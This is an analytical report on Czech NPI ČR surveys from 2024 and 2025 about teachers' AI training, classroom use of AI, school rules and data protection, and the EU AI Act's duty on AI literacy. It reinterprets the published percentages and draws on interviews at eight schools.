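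The 2024 figures also leave out the teachers who were least likely to have trained. In vocational schools, NPI ČR asked about training only if a teacher had come across AI tools. The training question has 337 answers, while 376 teachers answered an earlier question about whether they used AI. The numbers for basic schools and gymnasia, 731 answers on training and 829 on use, fit the same filter. Teachers who had never come across AI almost certainly had not attended a course on teaching with it. If they count as untrained, about 687 of 1,205 teachers, or 57%, had taken training in 2024.

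The 69% for 2025 may have a different base. NPI ČR describes it as a share of the teachers who responded, but doesn't specify in the running text who was asked the question. There are three possibilities, and the comparison with 2024 depends on which is right.

| Who received the question in 2025 | Share of all teachers trained, 2024 | Share of all teachers trained, 2025 | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
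| All teachers | 57% | 69% | 12 |
| Teachers who had come across AI | 57% | about 66% | about 9 |
| Only teachers who used AI | 57% | about 57% | 0 |

The middle row assumes that a little under a quarter of the teachers who didn't use AI had never come across it, as in 2024. The last row is unlikely, since the NPI had asked non-users the question the year before. The share of responding teachers with AI training therefore probably rose by 9 to 12 percentage points, about twice as much as a direct comparison of the published percentages suggests. The share of schools arranging training rose by much more.

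These figures cannot be assumed to represent all Czech teachers. The 69% describes volunteers from 15% of schools, and the national share is probably lower. It also covers teachers who had been to some training by September 2025, which could mean a single afternoon two years earlier. Keményová wrote that more than two thirds of teachers in Czechia were "already learning" about AI, which suggests more continuous training than the 69% figure requires.

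### Where teachers trained

NPI ČR gives the sources of training as shares of the 69% of teachers who had attended some. Multiplying these shares by 0.69 gives approximate shares of all the teachers asked.

| Who organised the training | Share of trained teachers | Share of all teachers asked |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher's school | 73% | 50% |
| Another body | 29% | 20% |
| The NPI | 20% | 14% |

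Half of the teachers had attended AI training organised by their own school, although 82% of leaders said their school had arranged some. If the schools in the two samples are alike, about three in five teachers at schools that offered training had attended it. The proportion could be higher, because a head who signed the staff up for an NPI webinar might count it as the school's training while the teachers count it as the NPI's. But even if every trained teacher had trained through their school, about one in six teachers at schools that offered training would not have attended.

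Teachers who had trained with another body, and could remember which one, most often named the Labour Office, regional training centres or AI dětem ("AI for children"), a non-profit that helps schools introduce AI. The Labour Office is a slightly surprising answer, since it is an employment service with no special role in schools.

The NPI had directly reached about one in seven of the teachers who answered. It was a fairly small provider compared with the schools, though some school workshops may have used its materials. Its attendance records can therefore cover only a minority of AI training.

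The shares in the first column add up to 122%, so if every trained teacher named at least one source, no more than 22% of them had used more than one. Most trained teachers had therefore learned about AI from a single kind of provider, though they may have attended several of its sessions.

### Leaders and teachers from the same schools

Some leaders and teachers in the 2024 data worked at the same schools, so comparing their answers removes one reason why their accounts might differ. In basic schools and gymnasia, 60% of these leaders said their school had organised training, and 62% of these teachers said they had attended some. Among all respondents from basic schools and gymnasia, the figures were 59% for leaders and 65% for teachers.

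The matched figures come from only 72 leaders and 309 teachers. With samples this small, the margin of error on the 2-point gap is at least 12 points, so the gap isn't meaningful. The leaders' 60% is also slightly high because it includes those who chose "other" as their form of support.

The close match doesn't show that nearly all trained teachers had trained at school, because one figure is a share of leaders and the other a share of teachers. The two could agree even if some teachers skipped their school's workshop and others took courses elsewhere. The 2025 answers suggest that this happens a lot, since 27% of trained teachers, or about 19% of all teachers, had not attended any training organised by their school.

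In vocational schools, 80% of the 36 leaders in the matched group reported training or other support, and 68% of the 213 teachers from the same schools had attended training. This 12-point gap is larger, but with so few leaders it could still be due to chance.

### Whether the same teachers keep returning

NPI ČR reasons that because schools offer more training but the share of trained teachers hasn't changed, the same teachers must be attending and deepening what they already know. If so, more workshops would do little for the remaining third of teachers, and schools would need another way to reach them.

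The 2024 question was whether teachers had taken part in any training on using AI in teaching, without specifying a period. If the wording was the same in 2025, both figures count everyone who had ever attended, so a stable share would mean that few new people had joined. It would not show whether earlier participants had returned for more training, since they could all have attended one session in 2023 and none since.

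Suppose instead that the 2025 question covered only the past year, and that the 2024 answers effectively did too because AI training was so new. If 64% of teachers attended in the first year and 69% in the second, between 33% and 64% attended in both. The published percentages are equally consistent with nearly all the same teachers attending both years and with every teacher in the country having attended some training by the end of the second.

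The two waves also had different respondents. In 2024 the NPI used answers from 1,449 teachers at roughly 360 schools, and in 2025 it used answers from 4,997 teachers at 838 schools. The average number of replies per school also rose, from 3.5 to 5.5 in basic schools and gymnasia and from 5.5 to 7.6 in vocational schools.

Slides by NPI ČR show that 1,900 teachers opened the 2024 questionnaire and 1,190 finished it. The 2025 sample was 2.6 times larger than even the number who opened the 2024 questionnaire.

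When a survey grows this much, the extra respondents are often people who would not have bothered to answer the year before. This may have happened in vocational schools, where the share of teachers who didn't know when their school had begun teaching under the revised curriculum rose from 16% to 28%. NPI ČR suggests that the higher number of replies and teacher turnover may be among the reasons for that rise, but it doesn't apply the same caution to the figures on AI training.

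An influx of less engaged teachers could hide a large increase in the share who had training. For example, if half of the 2025 respondents would not have answered in 2024, and 59% of that half had training, the other half must have been at 79% for the overall share to reach 69%. Among teachers comparable to those of 2024, the share would then have risen by 15 points instead of 5. There is no way to know whether anything like this happened, but the institute's inference holds only if it did not.

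Other answers also suggest that training reached teachers who weren't AI enthusiasts. School training is by far the most common kind, and a workshop for the whole staff brings in people who would never have signed up for a course. In the 2024 wave for vocational schools, NPI ČR found that 71% of the teachers who used AI had been trained, but so had 50% of those who knew of AI tools and didn't use them. The NPI concluded that attending training doesn't necessarily affect whether a teacher uses AI. That is reasonable, but by the same figures, 69% of trained teachers used AI, compared with 48% of untrained ones. Training may have encouraged some of them to use it, or teachers who already used AI may have been more likely to attend.

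There is some evidence for the institute's suspicion, though, because some teachers train much more than others. When NPI ČR asked vocational teachers in 2024 how they had prepared for the revised curriculum, computing teachers had used an average of four different forms of training and other teachers 2.7, while 13% of all those asked had used none. Those forms included reading articles, and the question wasn't about AI, but attendance at AI training is probably uneven too.

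NPI ČR also writes that teachers' willingness to attend has barely changed, but the survey measured attendance, which also depends on whether teachers are offered training and are able to go. In 2025, 77% of teachers said they had enough opportunities to train in digital trends, 18% said they hadn't, and 4% had not needed any. Even if all of the 18% were among the 31% without AI training, at least 13% of teachers had not trained in AI and did not report a lack of opportunities. A lack of opportunities therefore can't explain all of the non-attendance, but it could explain more than half.

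Newer teachers were more likely to lack such opportunities. Among the least experienced, 71% had enough of them, compared with 84% of those with more than 30 years in the job. NPI ČR gives several possible explanations, including that schools may offer more to senior staff, that younger teachers may feel more pressure to keep up, and that some had not been at their school long enough to attend anything. The last explanation matters for the claim about returning teachers, because when trained teachers retire and untrained ones replace them, the share with training can stay the same even while schools train new people every year.

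Attendance lists would show whether the same teachers keep coming back for AI training, if organisers could match the lists by person. The NPI has data of this kind for its own project, and its slides sort schools by the proportion of their teachers who took part. If it could identify individuals on its AI courses, it could count how many came once and how many came repeatedly. That count would cover only the NPI's part of the training. For the rest, it would be enough for the survey to ask teachers how many AI sessions they have attended and when the first one was. If the institute is right, few of the trained teachers in 2025 would have started within the past year and most would report several sessions.

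### How many teachers feel a need for AI training

AI was the training topic teachers wanted most in 2025. NPI ČR reports that 68% of the teachers asked, and three quarters of those at gymnasia, felt they needed further training in it. The second most wanted topic was using technology for pupils with different needs at basic schools, and preparing and adapting teaching materials at gymnasia and vocational schools.

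It is unclear which group of teachers the 68% refers to. "Teachers asked" most naturally means all teachers who answered the question. But the figure comes just after the finding that 83% of teachers felt a need for training in digital trends generally, and the NPI may have asked only those teachers which topics they needed. In that case, the 68% would be about 56% of all teachers.

Either way, many teachers must have been trained and still felt a need for more training. If 69% had been trained and 68% felt a need for more, the two groups add up to 137%, so at least 37% of teachers were in both. With the smaller base, at least 25% were in both.

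| Group | Share of all teachers if the base is everyone | Share of all teachers if the base is those with a need for digital training |
|---|---|---|
| Trained in AI, feel a need for more | 37% to 68% | 25% to 56% |
| Trained in AI, feel no need for more | 1% to 32% | 13% to 44% |
| Untrained, feel a need | 0% to 31% | 0% to 31% |
| Untrained, feel no need | 0% to 31% | 0% to 31% |

These ranges assume that mostly the same teachers answered both questions. The NPI could cross-tabulate the answers to replace the ranges with exact figures and show how many untrained teachers want training. The published results are compatible with almost all of them wanting it, or hardly any.

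The overlap shows that many teachers didn't think their training had been enough, though this doesn't prove that the training was poor. Teachers may realise how much there is to learn only after an introductory session, and the tools change so quickly that a workshop from 2023 was out of date by 2025.

Teachers who feel they need training also may not want it. Keményová wrote that 68% of teachers want to learn to work with AI, and NPI ČR itself switches between "need" and "interest". A teacher can believe that AI has become part of the job and feel obliged to learn about it, but still not want the training. This is quite likely given teachers' other demands. In 2024, 59% of vocational teachers told the NPI that the revised curriculum came with pressure for constant professional development, and 74% complained of a high workload. The 68% is good evidence that most respondents felt underprepared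 for AI, but it does not reliably predict how many would attend training, because the 2025 survey did not ask them to commit to any.

### What kind of training teachers prefer

Teachers, like leaders, favoured webinars most, followed by training for several teachers from one school. Leaders were keener than teachers on every format offered to both groups. The two groups ranked these formats in much the same order, except that teachers preferred one-day courses in person to those online, and interviews with experts to individual mentoring.

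Leaders would also pay for webinars and staff sessions. NPI ČR found above-average interest in visits to other schools and online meetings to share experience, but below-average willingness to pay for them. It advises providers to explain the value of these formats better, although leaders may expect teachers to exchange experience for free. Leaders would be relatively willing to pay for intensive courses lasting several days, but few people ask for them. Interviews with experts rank low among leaders for both interest and willingness to pay, so the teachers who like them will probably depend on free ones.

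Asked in an optional open question to describe useful support they had not yet come across, teachers most often mentioned individual consultations, AI as a topic, and practical content. Mentoring ranked low when teachers chose from a list that included webinars, which are familiar and easy to fit into a day. The open question was instead about what they had been missing, and only about a quarter of schools offered individual consultations on AI. Teachers who answer an optional question may also have problems that are more specific than their colleagues' and that a webinar for hundreds of people can't address.

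Teachers already wanted practical content in 2024, when the form of support they most wanted from the NPI was a chance to try out practical things for their lessons (70% in basic schools and gymnasia, 65% in vocational schools). NPI ČR reported that only 25% of vocational teachers whose schools had begun teaching under the revised curriculum had attended a course of this kind. One vocational teacher wrote that the staff had been trained in digital literacy but nobody had explained how to use it in teaching. That training was about digital skills in general, but an AI workshop can easily have the same fault if it demonstrates a chatbot without showing how to use it in a lesson.

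The leaders' answers to the open question were mainly about money for equipment and for free access to applications. Support with teaching methods came second, and individual consultations or mentoring third.

### Teachers who see no need

NPI ČR reports that 634 teachers felt no need for any training in digital trends. If they are the 17% who remain after the 83% who did feel a need, only about 3,700 of the 4,997 teachers answered this question, and the rest had presumably given up before reaching it. As with the leaders, those who gave up were probably less interested in the subject, so the true share who see no need is likely higher.

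| Main reason for seeing no need for digital training | Share of the 634 teachers |
|---|---|
| Current skills are sufficient | 33% |
| Little relevance to the subject or the pupils' age | 15% |
| Age or approaching retirement | 14% |
| General rejection of digitalisation, or feeling overwhelmed by technology | 11% |
| Lack of time | 9% |
| Need to put existing knowledge into practice first | 9% |

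These reasons concern digital training as a whole, and the institute doesn't give separate ones for AI. Outright rejection is rare, at about 2% of all the teachers who answered. A teacher of six-year-olds who sees little use for digital tools may well be right, and so may a teacher who wants to try out what the last course covered before taking another.

Some teachers said they did not need training because they lacked time. This is an odd reason, and they may have meant that they could not fit training in. If so, a shorter course, or one during working hours, might change their answer.

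## Rules, tools and classroom use in the same survey

Most of the schools that helped their teachers with AI had no school-wide rules for using it. In the 2025 survey, 91% of leaders reported some support, but NPI ČR found school-wide rules at fewer than a third of schools. At least 60% of schools must therefore have given support without such rules. A teacher at one of these schools may have attended a workshop on chatbots and still had to decide alone when pupils could use one and how to mark the resulting work.

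### Strategies and rules

Only a tenth of schools had a worked-out strategy for AI. These strategies were more common at gymnasia (17%) and vocational schools (14%) than at basic schools (7%). NPI ČR attributes the difference partly to pupils' ages, but doesn't explain what counted as a strategy.

Almost all schools (94%) have general rules for working with digital technology. Only eight in ten gymnasia have such rules, and only 42% coordinate the use of technology across subjects, yet gymnasia are the most likely to have a strategy for AI. Perhaps they wrote one because older pupils were already handing in AI-generated essays, rather than as part of a wider digital plan.

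Leaders who had come across AI also described their school's approach to it. The 2023 and 2024 figures come from NPI ČR's comparison of the earlier waves and exclude vocational schools.

| School's approach to AI | Basic schools and gymnasia, 2023 | Basic schools and gymnasia, 2024 | All three types, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allows it under set conditions | 23% | 25% | about 31% |
| Leaves its use to individual teachers | not offered | 45% | 61% |
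| Has not dealt with it | 77% | 30% | 8% |
| Bans it | close to 0% | close to 0% | two schools |

The share of schools that said they had not dealt with AI fell by 47 points between 2023 and 2024, but much of that fall may be due to a new answer option rather than a change in what schools did. In 2024 the NPI added an option for schools that left the matter to teachers, and 45% of leaders chose it. In 2023, leaders of such schools had little choice but to answer that the school wasn't dealing with AI.

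The first row is a better guide to how many schools set rules. The share of schools with their own conditions rose slowly, from 23% to 25% to about 31%, while the share giving support rose from about a quarter to nine in ten. The last 6-point rise may come partly from the inclusion of vocational schools, which set rules more often than basic schools do. The wording also differs slightly, because the 2025 answer was about rules that specify when AI is allowed.

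NPI ČR concludes that schools have found their own way of coping with AI, often by consciously passing responsibility to teachers. The answers don't show whether schools did this consciously, because a head who had never raised the question with staff could choose the same option as one who had discussed it with them for months.

Schools tell parents of younger pupils little about AI. About two thirds of schools talk to parents about how they use digital technology. In these conversations, the rules for AI are a common topic at gymnasia and vocational schools but the least common topic at basic schools.

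### Free accounts and pupils' data

In 2025, 86% of schools relied on free access to AI tools, and 9% had bought licences for their teachers. According to NPI ČR's comparison of the earlier waves, 29% of basic schools and gymnasia relied on free access in 2023 and 62% in 2024, while the share with licences for teachers rose from 1% to 4%. Hardly any school had bought licences for pupils. As with the rules, many of the schools now using free accounts had previously said they hadn't dealt with access at all.

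Limited funding is one likely reason. Among school leaders who thought current funding wouldn't be enough to maintain their equipment, NPI ČR found that two thirds would spend extra money on renewing hardware and only 16% on software and licences.

The NPI instead advises schools to use AI under a school licence, inside the Microsoft 365 or Google Workspace environment they already have, its spokesperson, Veronika Lucká Loosová, told Keményová. In practice, she said, pupils and teachers mostly use general chatbots such as ChatGPT, followed by Gemini and Copilot, and tools made for teaching are not widely used.

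The main reason for the advice is to protect personal data. Whatever a teacher types into a chatbot goes to the company that runs it. NPI ČR's *Umělá inteligence a právo ve škole* (2025), a set of legal questions and answers, warns that a careless prompt can disclose personal data, and that the risk is greatest with tools that train their models on what users enter. It recommends accounts that the school manages and tools that don't use the data for training, and gives the education versions of Copilot and Gemini as examples. Teachers should still use invented names and anonymised details. *Moderní škola v digitální době* (2026), a leaflet for a conference in May 2026, says bluntly never to enter the names, birth numbers or addresses of pupils or staff, or the passwords to school systems.

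School accounts also reduce paperwork, because the 2025 guidance drops NPI ČR's earlier advice to obtain parents' consent as long as pupils use accounts set up by the school, respect the tools' conditions and age limits, and use AI in line with the school's programme. The school must still protect the data and inform parents. NPI ČR also expects it to keep a list of the AI tools it uses, show parents the list on request, and check each tool's settings beforehand.

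The 86% could well include schools that follow this advice. A school whose existing Google or Microsoft subscription includes a chatbot at no extra charge may have answered that it uses free access. Other schools may have given the same answer because their teachers log in to ChatGPT with private addresses. The published results don't separate the two groups or show how often anyone enters pupils' data. They do show that few schools had paid for protection, so it matters what kind of free accounts schools used.

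### How many teachers use AI

In 2023, 29% of teachers at basic schools and gymnasia used generative AI for work or in private. The figure was 54% in 2024, with vocational schools included, and about eight in ten in 2025. Almost all school leaders used AI in 2025. In vocational schools in 2024, NPI ČR found that 67% of leaders used it, compared with 55% of teachers.

Of the teachers who used AI in 2025, 32% described their use as regular, 48% as occasional and 20% as exceptional. Regular users were therefore about a quarter of all the teachers who answered.

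Among teachers who use AI, 80% use it to prepare lessons and 54% use it in class. Keményová reported both figures as shares of all the teachers surveyed. The mistake is easy to make because the summary of NPI ČR's report says that eight in ten teachers use AI and then that "they" most often use it for preparation (80%). The report's chapter on AI is clearer and adds that the users who work with AI in class make up 44% of all teachers.

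If 54% of users equals 44% of all teachers, then about 81% of teachers are users. The other figure, 80% of users, is therefore about 65% of all teachers.

| What teachers use AI for at least once a month | Share of AI users | Share of all teachers who answered |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing lessons | 80% | about 65% |
| Personal life | 74% | about 60% |
| Teaching in class | 54% | 44% |

The 65% could be off by a point or two in either direction because the published figures are rounded. So about a third of the teachers did not regularly prepare lessons with AI, compared with the fifth that Keményová's article implies. Fewer than half used it in class.

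Use has still grown quickly. At basic schools and gymnasia, the share of teachers preparing lessons with AI rose from 17% in 2023 to 40% in 2024, and the share using it in class rose from 9% to 17%. The jump to 65% and 44% in 2025 is less certain because of the new question about frequency. The NPI counted only monthly use, which left out occasional users it would have included before, but asking about each activity separately may have reminded teachers of uses they would have forgotten to tick. The 2025 figures also include vocational teachers, unlike the earlier ones.

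"Using AI in class" covers a teacher's demonstration as well as pupils' own work. At least half of the teachers who use AI in class every month show pupils how to phrase a question, study with a chatbot, and generate text or images.

Teachers use AI least for marking. Of those who set homework, 69% never use AI to correct it, with the highest share at basic schools (76%) and the lowest at vocational schools (54%). NPI ČR allows teachers to use a chatbot to help word a written assessment, but they must decide the mark themselves and be able to defend it, because the EU's data protection regulation restricts fully automated decisions that are this significant.

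### What pupils may do

About 55% of teachers let pupils use AI in lessons at least sometimes. The share is 43% at basic schools, down 4 points since 2024, and 73% at gymnasia and vocational schools, up 8 points.

The fall at basic schools may not be real. At most about 700 basic-school teachers could have answered in 2024, so chance alone could produce a fall of roughly this size. The much larger 2025 sample may also have included less enthusiastic teachers. NPI ČR calls the change stagnation or a slight decline. Even so, permission didn't grow at basic schools in a year when teachers' own use of AI rose so much.

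Pupils' age explains a good part of the gap between the types of school. In the 2024 sample, 35% of basic-school teachers taught only the first stage. If that share was the same in 2025 and none of those teachers allowed AI, about 66% of the other basic-school teachers allowed it, which is close to the 73% at gymnasia and vocational schools. Some fifth-grade teachers surely allow it, so the figure for the upper grades is lower than 66%. Still, the low average at basic schools needn't mean that their teachers are hostile to AI.

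NPI ČR asked teachers by which grade it is time to start teaching pupils about AI systematically, and up to which grade it is not yet too late to start. Sixty percent of teachers said it is time by grade 5, and 83% said by grade 6, when pupils are 11 or 12. Only 48% thought that grade 6 was not yet too late. NPI ČR puts the ideal start in grades 5 and 6, though the last figure suggests that about half of teachers would rather not wait until grade 6.

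Age limits can complicate starting that early. Providers usually set them for their accounts, and NPI ČR tells schools to check and respect them. Some tools have no limit, but a class of eleven-year-olds may be too young to sign up for the chatbot their teacher uses.

Besides age, the most common reasons teachers give for not allowing AI are that they want pupils to think for themselves or see no need for it. Others mention a ban on phones, a shortage of tablets, missing internet access or their own inexperience. Where pupils may use AI, they mostly ask it questions and judge the answers critically. Two fifths of teachers let pupils use it to find ideas for creative work. Pupils at vocational schools use it more for solving problems and less for pictures or languages.

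Teachers regulate AI use less in homework than in lessons. Among teachers who have come across AI and set homework, about a tenth don't address its use in class, while a quarter don't address it for work done at home. For honest assessment, homework should be the more regulated of the two, because a teacher can watch pupils in a classroom but has little idea how they wrote an essay the night before.

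### Marking and the quality of teaching

The obstacle teachers named most often to using AI more often or more effectively in class was uncertainty over how to assess work that pupils produce with it (40%). Far fewer named lack of time (18%) or the worry that using AI is cheating (16%), while 39% said that nothing held them back.

These percentages probably leave out teachers who never use AI in lessons, because NPI ČR reports their reasons separately. Those teachers mostly feel no need for AI because their current methods work, or they cite the children's age and a lack of time. Clearer marking rules would do little to help them. But a school could remove the obstacle for the 40% without buying anything or sending anyone on a course.

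Of teachers who use AI in class at least once a month, more than two fifths couldn't judge its effect on the quality of teaching. A quarter saw an improvement, another quarter saw no difference, and 7% thought that quality had suffered. The report's summary again gives some of these figures as shares of teachers in general, but regular classroom users who saw an improvement make up only about 11% of all teachers, and those who saw harm about 3%.

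Opinion hasn't shifted much either. In 2024, 28% of teachers at basic schools and gymnasia and 33% at vocational schools saw a positive effect. Those who saw one in 2025 reported more varied lessons, more interested pupils, and faster, more creative preparation. NPI ČR notes that much of the perceived benefit comes through preparation. Saving teachers time is useful, but it doesn't show whether pupils learned more, which the survey did not measure.

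### Teachers' discretion and school rules

Teachers in the survey want freedom to decide whether and how to use AI in their lessons, and there are good reasons to give it to them. Pupils at one basic school may range in age from six to fifteen. A chatbot that helps a vocational pupil check a calculation may spoil an exercise in writing a paragraph unaided, and the teacher is best placed to judge when it helps. Detailed rules also go out of date when the tools change every few months. A strict head could do more harm than an uninvolved one, and NPI ČR holds that a complete ban on AI in teaching has no basis in law.

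But the same teachers want their school to clarify the rules, which a colleague's workshop on prompts doesn't do. Pupils with eight teachers may face eight different policies, so work praised in one subject may count as cheating in another.

Data protection is an even stronger reason. The school must inform parents, keep a list of tools and check their settings, and a head can't do this without knowing which tools staff use. If each teacher picks a free chatbot, the list will be wrong within weeks.

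The NPI favours common rules, but not ones that a head writes alone. Lucká Loosová warned in Keményová's article against introducing various tools without checking their effect on security and personal data. She said the approach that works is for school leaders to involve teachers in discussing the rules. She added that teachers often still lack both a basic framework of school rules and sufficient help with teaching methods from their leaders. Her remark about insufficient help is striking because she is the spokesperson for the NPI, which had just reported support at 91% of schools.

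The non-profit AI dětem sees the demand for rules first-hand. Its co-founder Eva Nečasová says interest in AI is no longer confined to progressive schools. According to Keményová, basic and secondary schools are now mainly working out what to allow, what to forbid and how to use the tools safely. Pupils and parents should help shape the rules, according to her article. Some schools are also considering children's wellbeing, changes to what they teach, or the use of AI in assessment. The schools that turn to AI dětem are presumably among those more interested in AI, so its experience may not reflect the situation in other schools.

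A school can decide centrally which accounts are safe, what nobody may type into them and how pupils must declare the use of AI in homework, and still let each teacher decide whether a lesson needs a chatbot. The 2025 answers add up to 100%, so leaders apparently had to pick one approach, and a school that combines the two could have ended up in either group. Some of the 61% may therefore have more rules than their answer indicates. The case for a common rule is much stronger than the case for discretion on marking and personal data, but 40% are unsure how to assess pupils' work, which suggests that many schools don't have such a rule.

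### The AI Act and the training of staff

Article 4 of the AI Act, the EU regulation on artificial intelligence, has applied since 2 February 2025, about seven months before the survey. It originally required "providers" and "deployers", roughly those who supply AI systems and the organisations that use them, to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on 24 July 2026, weakened this duty. Organisations must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among staff who work with AI, taking into account what those people already know and whom the systems will affect, but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. According to the preamble, a strict obligation didn't suit every organisation and was a burden on smaller firms in particular. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus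 on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the European Commission had proposed to drop the direct obligation and that the European Parliament insisted on keeping it in the weaker form.

The article's wording does not exempt schools. The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, in its guidance *AI literacy*, reads the article as covering organisations of any size in any sector, including those that only use chatbots. On that reading, a Czech school that has its teachers work with Copilot is a deployer. It is less clear how the article applies when a teacher works at home with a private ChatGPT account that the school never arranged or approved.

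A search found no Czech statement that applies Article 4 to schools, so it is unknown whether Czech authorities read it this way. In November 2025 NPI ČR told schools that they must comply with the AI Act, but its answers on the law don't mention the duty to support staff. The country also had no working supervision of AI by late summer 2026. The Czech Telecommunication Office's *CTU to strengthen supervision of AI starting in September* (2026), a press release of 31 August, announced a new unit of a head and three experts, which would exercise the office's supervisory powers only once the necessary Czech legislation had passed. The release doesn't mention schools.

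If an authority did apply it, most schools would probably have little to fear. The law prescribes no format, length or certificate, so even a single workshop could count as a measure. But the Bundesnetzagentur expects organisations to keep their staff's knowledge up to date, and recommends that they record what each measure covered, how long it lasted and who took part. Czech schools that kept such records would have the details missing from the 91% figure.

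## Interviews, inspections and other surveys of Czech schools

A few weeks before its 2025 survey, the NPI interviewed 27 staff at eight basic schools about how they had come to use digital technology over the previous five years or so. It held the 18 interviews between late May and early July. The staff's accounts give some idea of what a head could have meant by "training" or "support" when answering the survey that autumn.

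The eight schools weren't typical. The institute considered only schools that had used its project, and looked for ones that had rated their own digital state as good in its 2024 survey, because it wanted to describe cases where the support had worked as intended. It gave up on covering different regions when it had trouble finding people with time to talk. Five of the schools teach all nine grades and have room for 300 to 950 pupils. The other three teach only the first stage and have 60 to 80 places.

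The interviewers aimed to speak with school leaders, computing teachers and teachers of other subjects. They asked people to draw a timeline of the past five years and to grade the school's digital state then and now. They also asked which help from the NPI had been useful. That is hard to answer frankly when the NPI is asking, though several interviewees did criticise its courses. Neither interview guide includes a question on AI, so little can be inferred from a school not mentioning it.

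### AI training at the eight schools

AI came up in the accounts of five schools. At one medium-sized school, a session on generative AI was the only digital training most of the staff had attended. It gave them a basic idea of what the tools could do and helped them get over their initial shyness. At another school, which specialises in computing, the whole staff had four days of AI training, four hours a day, and responded well to it. That school also lets pupils use AI, and its ICT coordinator thought there was no longer any point in setting reports and similar homework. The heads of both schools could have given the same answer about training in the NPI's survey.

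Neither school seems to have got its AI training from the NPI's project. Only two people from the first school had taken part in it. Twelve people from the computing school had spent a total of 63 hours on it, far less than the 192 hours that 12 people would spend on a 16-hour course. This fits the teachers' survey, in which far more trained teachers named their own school as the organiser than named the NPI.

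A small private school with about six teachers is harder to classify, because heads might disagree about whether what it did counts as support with AI. Its ICT coordinator added AI to the school's programme in 2024, and teachers used it to prepare lessons. The coordinator also used it to help write the detailed assessments that the school requires. Pupils didn't get to use it, partly because the tools required registration. The coordinator said that some pupils knew chatbots from home but didn't know they needed to check the answers. The staff had never trained together in digital skills. The head sent teachers offers of courses to choose from, but they rarely had time to go.

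At the largest of the eight schools, a new ICT coordinator planned to train colleagues in Microsoft's office software, including its AI assistant Copilot. Teachers at the second largest liked short, practical courses, such as one on AI in Czech lessons. When the interviewers asked what training was missing, some people named AI, especially Copilot, which they already had in the software they used every day.

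### How training spread and where it stopped

The NPI's project typically reached a handful of people at each school. The NPI gives an average of eight participants per participating school, though its own totals work out at nearly nine. At five of the eight schools in the interviews, no more than three people had taken part. Only 751 schools had a lecturer come to train the whole staff. By mid-2025, participants had received about nine and a half hours of training each over more than three years.

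Whether this training reached other teachers depended on what the participants did afterwards. Usually a head or deputy forwarded course offers and teachers picked what interested them, with no plan for the whole school. Most of the schools had two groups of teachers, one that tried new tools and went on courses and another, often made up of older teachers, that kept to its usual methods. Organised sharing was rare, and a deputy head at one large school said that teachers who came back from a course didn't feel competent enough to pass on what they had learned.

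The largest school tried to train its whole staff internally in the design tool Canva, but the ICT coordinator who led the session found the group too big. The coordinator also disliked pushing colleagues into anything and would have asked the school's management to do it. Two of the small schools found training easier. At one, the whole staff met regularly to plan lessons, teachers watched each other teach, and one person could attend a course and report back to everyone.

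The two camps lend some support to the NPI's suspicion that the same teachers keep returning for training while others never come. But the AI sessions at two of the schools reached most or all of the staff, presumably including people who avoided other digital courses. The pattern may therefore be weaker for AI than for digital training in general, as head teachers seem more willing to treat AI as a matter for everyone.

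The interviews also help explain why webinars were the most popular format in the survey. When a teacher leaves for a day, somebody has to take the lessons, and the teacher may have to repay the favour later. The largest school's management tried to keep costs down, so its staff mostly trained in their free time and on free courses. At the private school, teachers preferred training in person and said they learned more from it, but they had no time to go. When the school bought new tablets, its bursar went to the training because the teachers couldn't, and the teachers watched an instructional video instead. Another small school had a generous founder, and nobody there could remember the school turning down a request for training.

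Teachers who tick "webinar" on a questionnaire may therefore be choosing what they can fit in, even if they would learn more in another way. A provider that relied on the ranking alone would offer more webinars, although paying for substitute teachers might help more.

### What happened after the training

The second largest school used the NPI's project far more than the other seven, with 48 people and over 500 hours of training. After 2021, its management also required teachers to note in the class register when they had developed pupils' digital skills, and it checked the entries. Staff estimated that about a third of teachers had used digital tools before the requirement, and that the share rose considerably during the checks, then fell back to about half when management relaxed them. Some teachers had used technology where it made no educational sense.

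This happened with digital tools in general, and it could easily happen with AI. The 2025 survey was taken while heads were pushing AI as a new topic, so it will have recorded activity that may not last.

Other schools lost momentum less dramatically. The ICT coordinator at the computing school used to hold meetings four or five times a year for teachers to share what had worked, but stopped when other duties as deputy head took over. A geography teacher there had liked an NPI webinar but could no longer open the recording. At the largest school, a computing teacher had trained colleagues in office software and given them prepared lesson material, but they still didn't feel confident enough to teach it. Teachers at several schools said they valued training they could use the next day and materials they could return to.

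NPI ČR traces most of these problems to weak leadership of the teaching staff. This explanation is convincing where nobody had decided who should teach what, or where a promising routine depended on one busy person. It is less convincing for the shortage of time and money, because a better leader can set aside an afternoon for joint planning but can't provide substitute teachers.

People at the same school sometimes described it quite differently. The deputy head of the second largest school spoke of a young, adaptable staff and little resistance to the new curriculum, but computing teachers there said some colleagues had told them outright that they wouldn't teach digital skills. The computing teachers also believed that word processing had moved into Czech lessons, while a language teacher thought it was still taught in computing. Across the eight schools, leaders often said digital teaching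 ran smoothly, but some of their teachers disagreed.

Only one leader per school could answer the 2025 survey, so disagreements of this kind could not appear in the leaders' figures. Leaders may also judge AI from their own experience, which has tended to be greater than teachers'. In 2024, 60% of leaders used AI, compared with 53% of teachers. NPI ČR found that among those who did not yet use it, 59% of leaders and 50% of teachers planned to start. The pattern was the same among leaders and teachers from the same schools.

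The interviews can't show how common any of this is, and they leave out gymnasia and vocational schools. But the NPI chose schools where it expected to find success. If people who attended training often didn't pass on what they learned even there, training probably spread no better at less interested schools.

### Inspections and random samples

Inspectors from the Czech School Inspectorate (Česká školní inspekce) who sit in on lessons can see whether pupils use AI and what the teacher does when a chatbot gets something wrong. NPI ČR cites two of the Inspectorate's 2024 publications, a thematic report on pupils' digital competence and the national report on ICILS 2023, an international study of pupils' computer skills. Both came out before the 2025 survey, so they can't confirm or contradict its figures on support with AI.

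Inspectors who relied on documents or heads' statements would share many of the survey's weaknesses. In the interviews, the head of one small school said that it had already met most of the requirements of the revised curriculum, and that it now at least had them in writing for the Inspectorate. At the school with the class registers, the entries made lessons look better than they were.

TALIS 2024, the latest round of an international survey of teachers by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), offers a different kind of check on the NPI's figures. Its organisers choose schools and teachers at random, so they are no more likely to approach enthusiasts than sceptics. The comparison below doesn't include the survey's Czech results on AI or any inspection findings from 2025 and 2026, so it can't show how closely the NPI's figures would match results from a random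 sample or from observed lessons.

### Teachers in spring 2023

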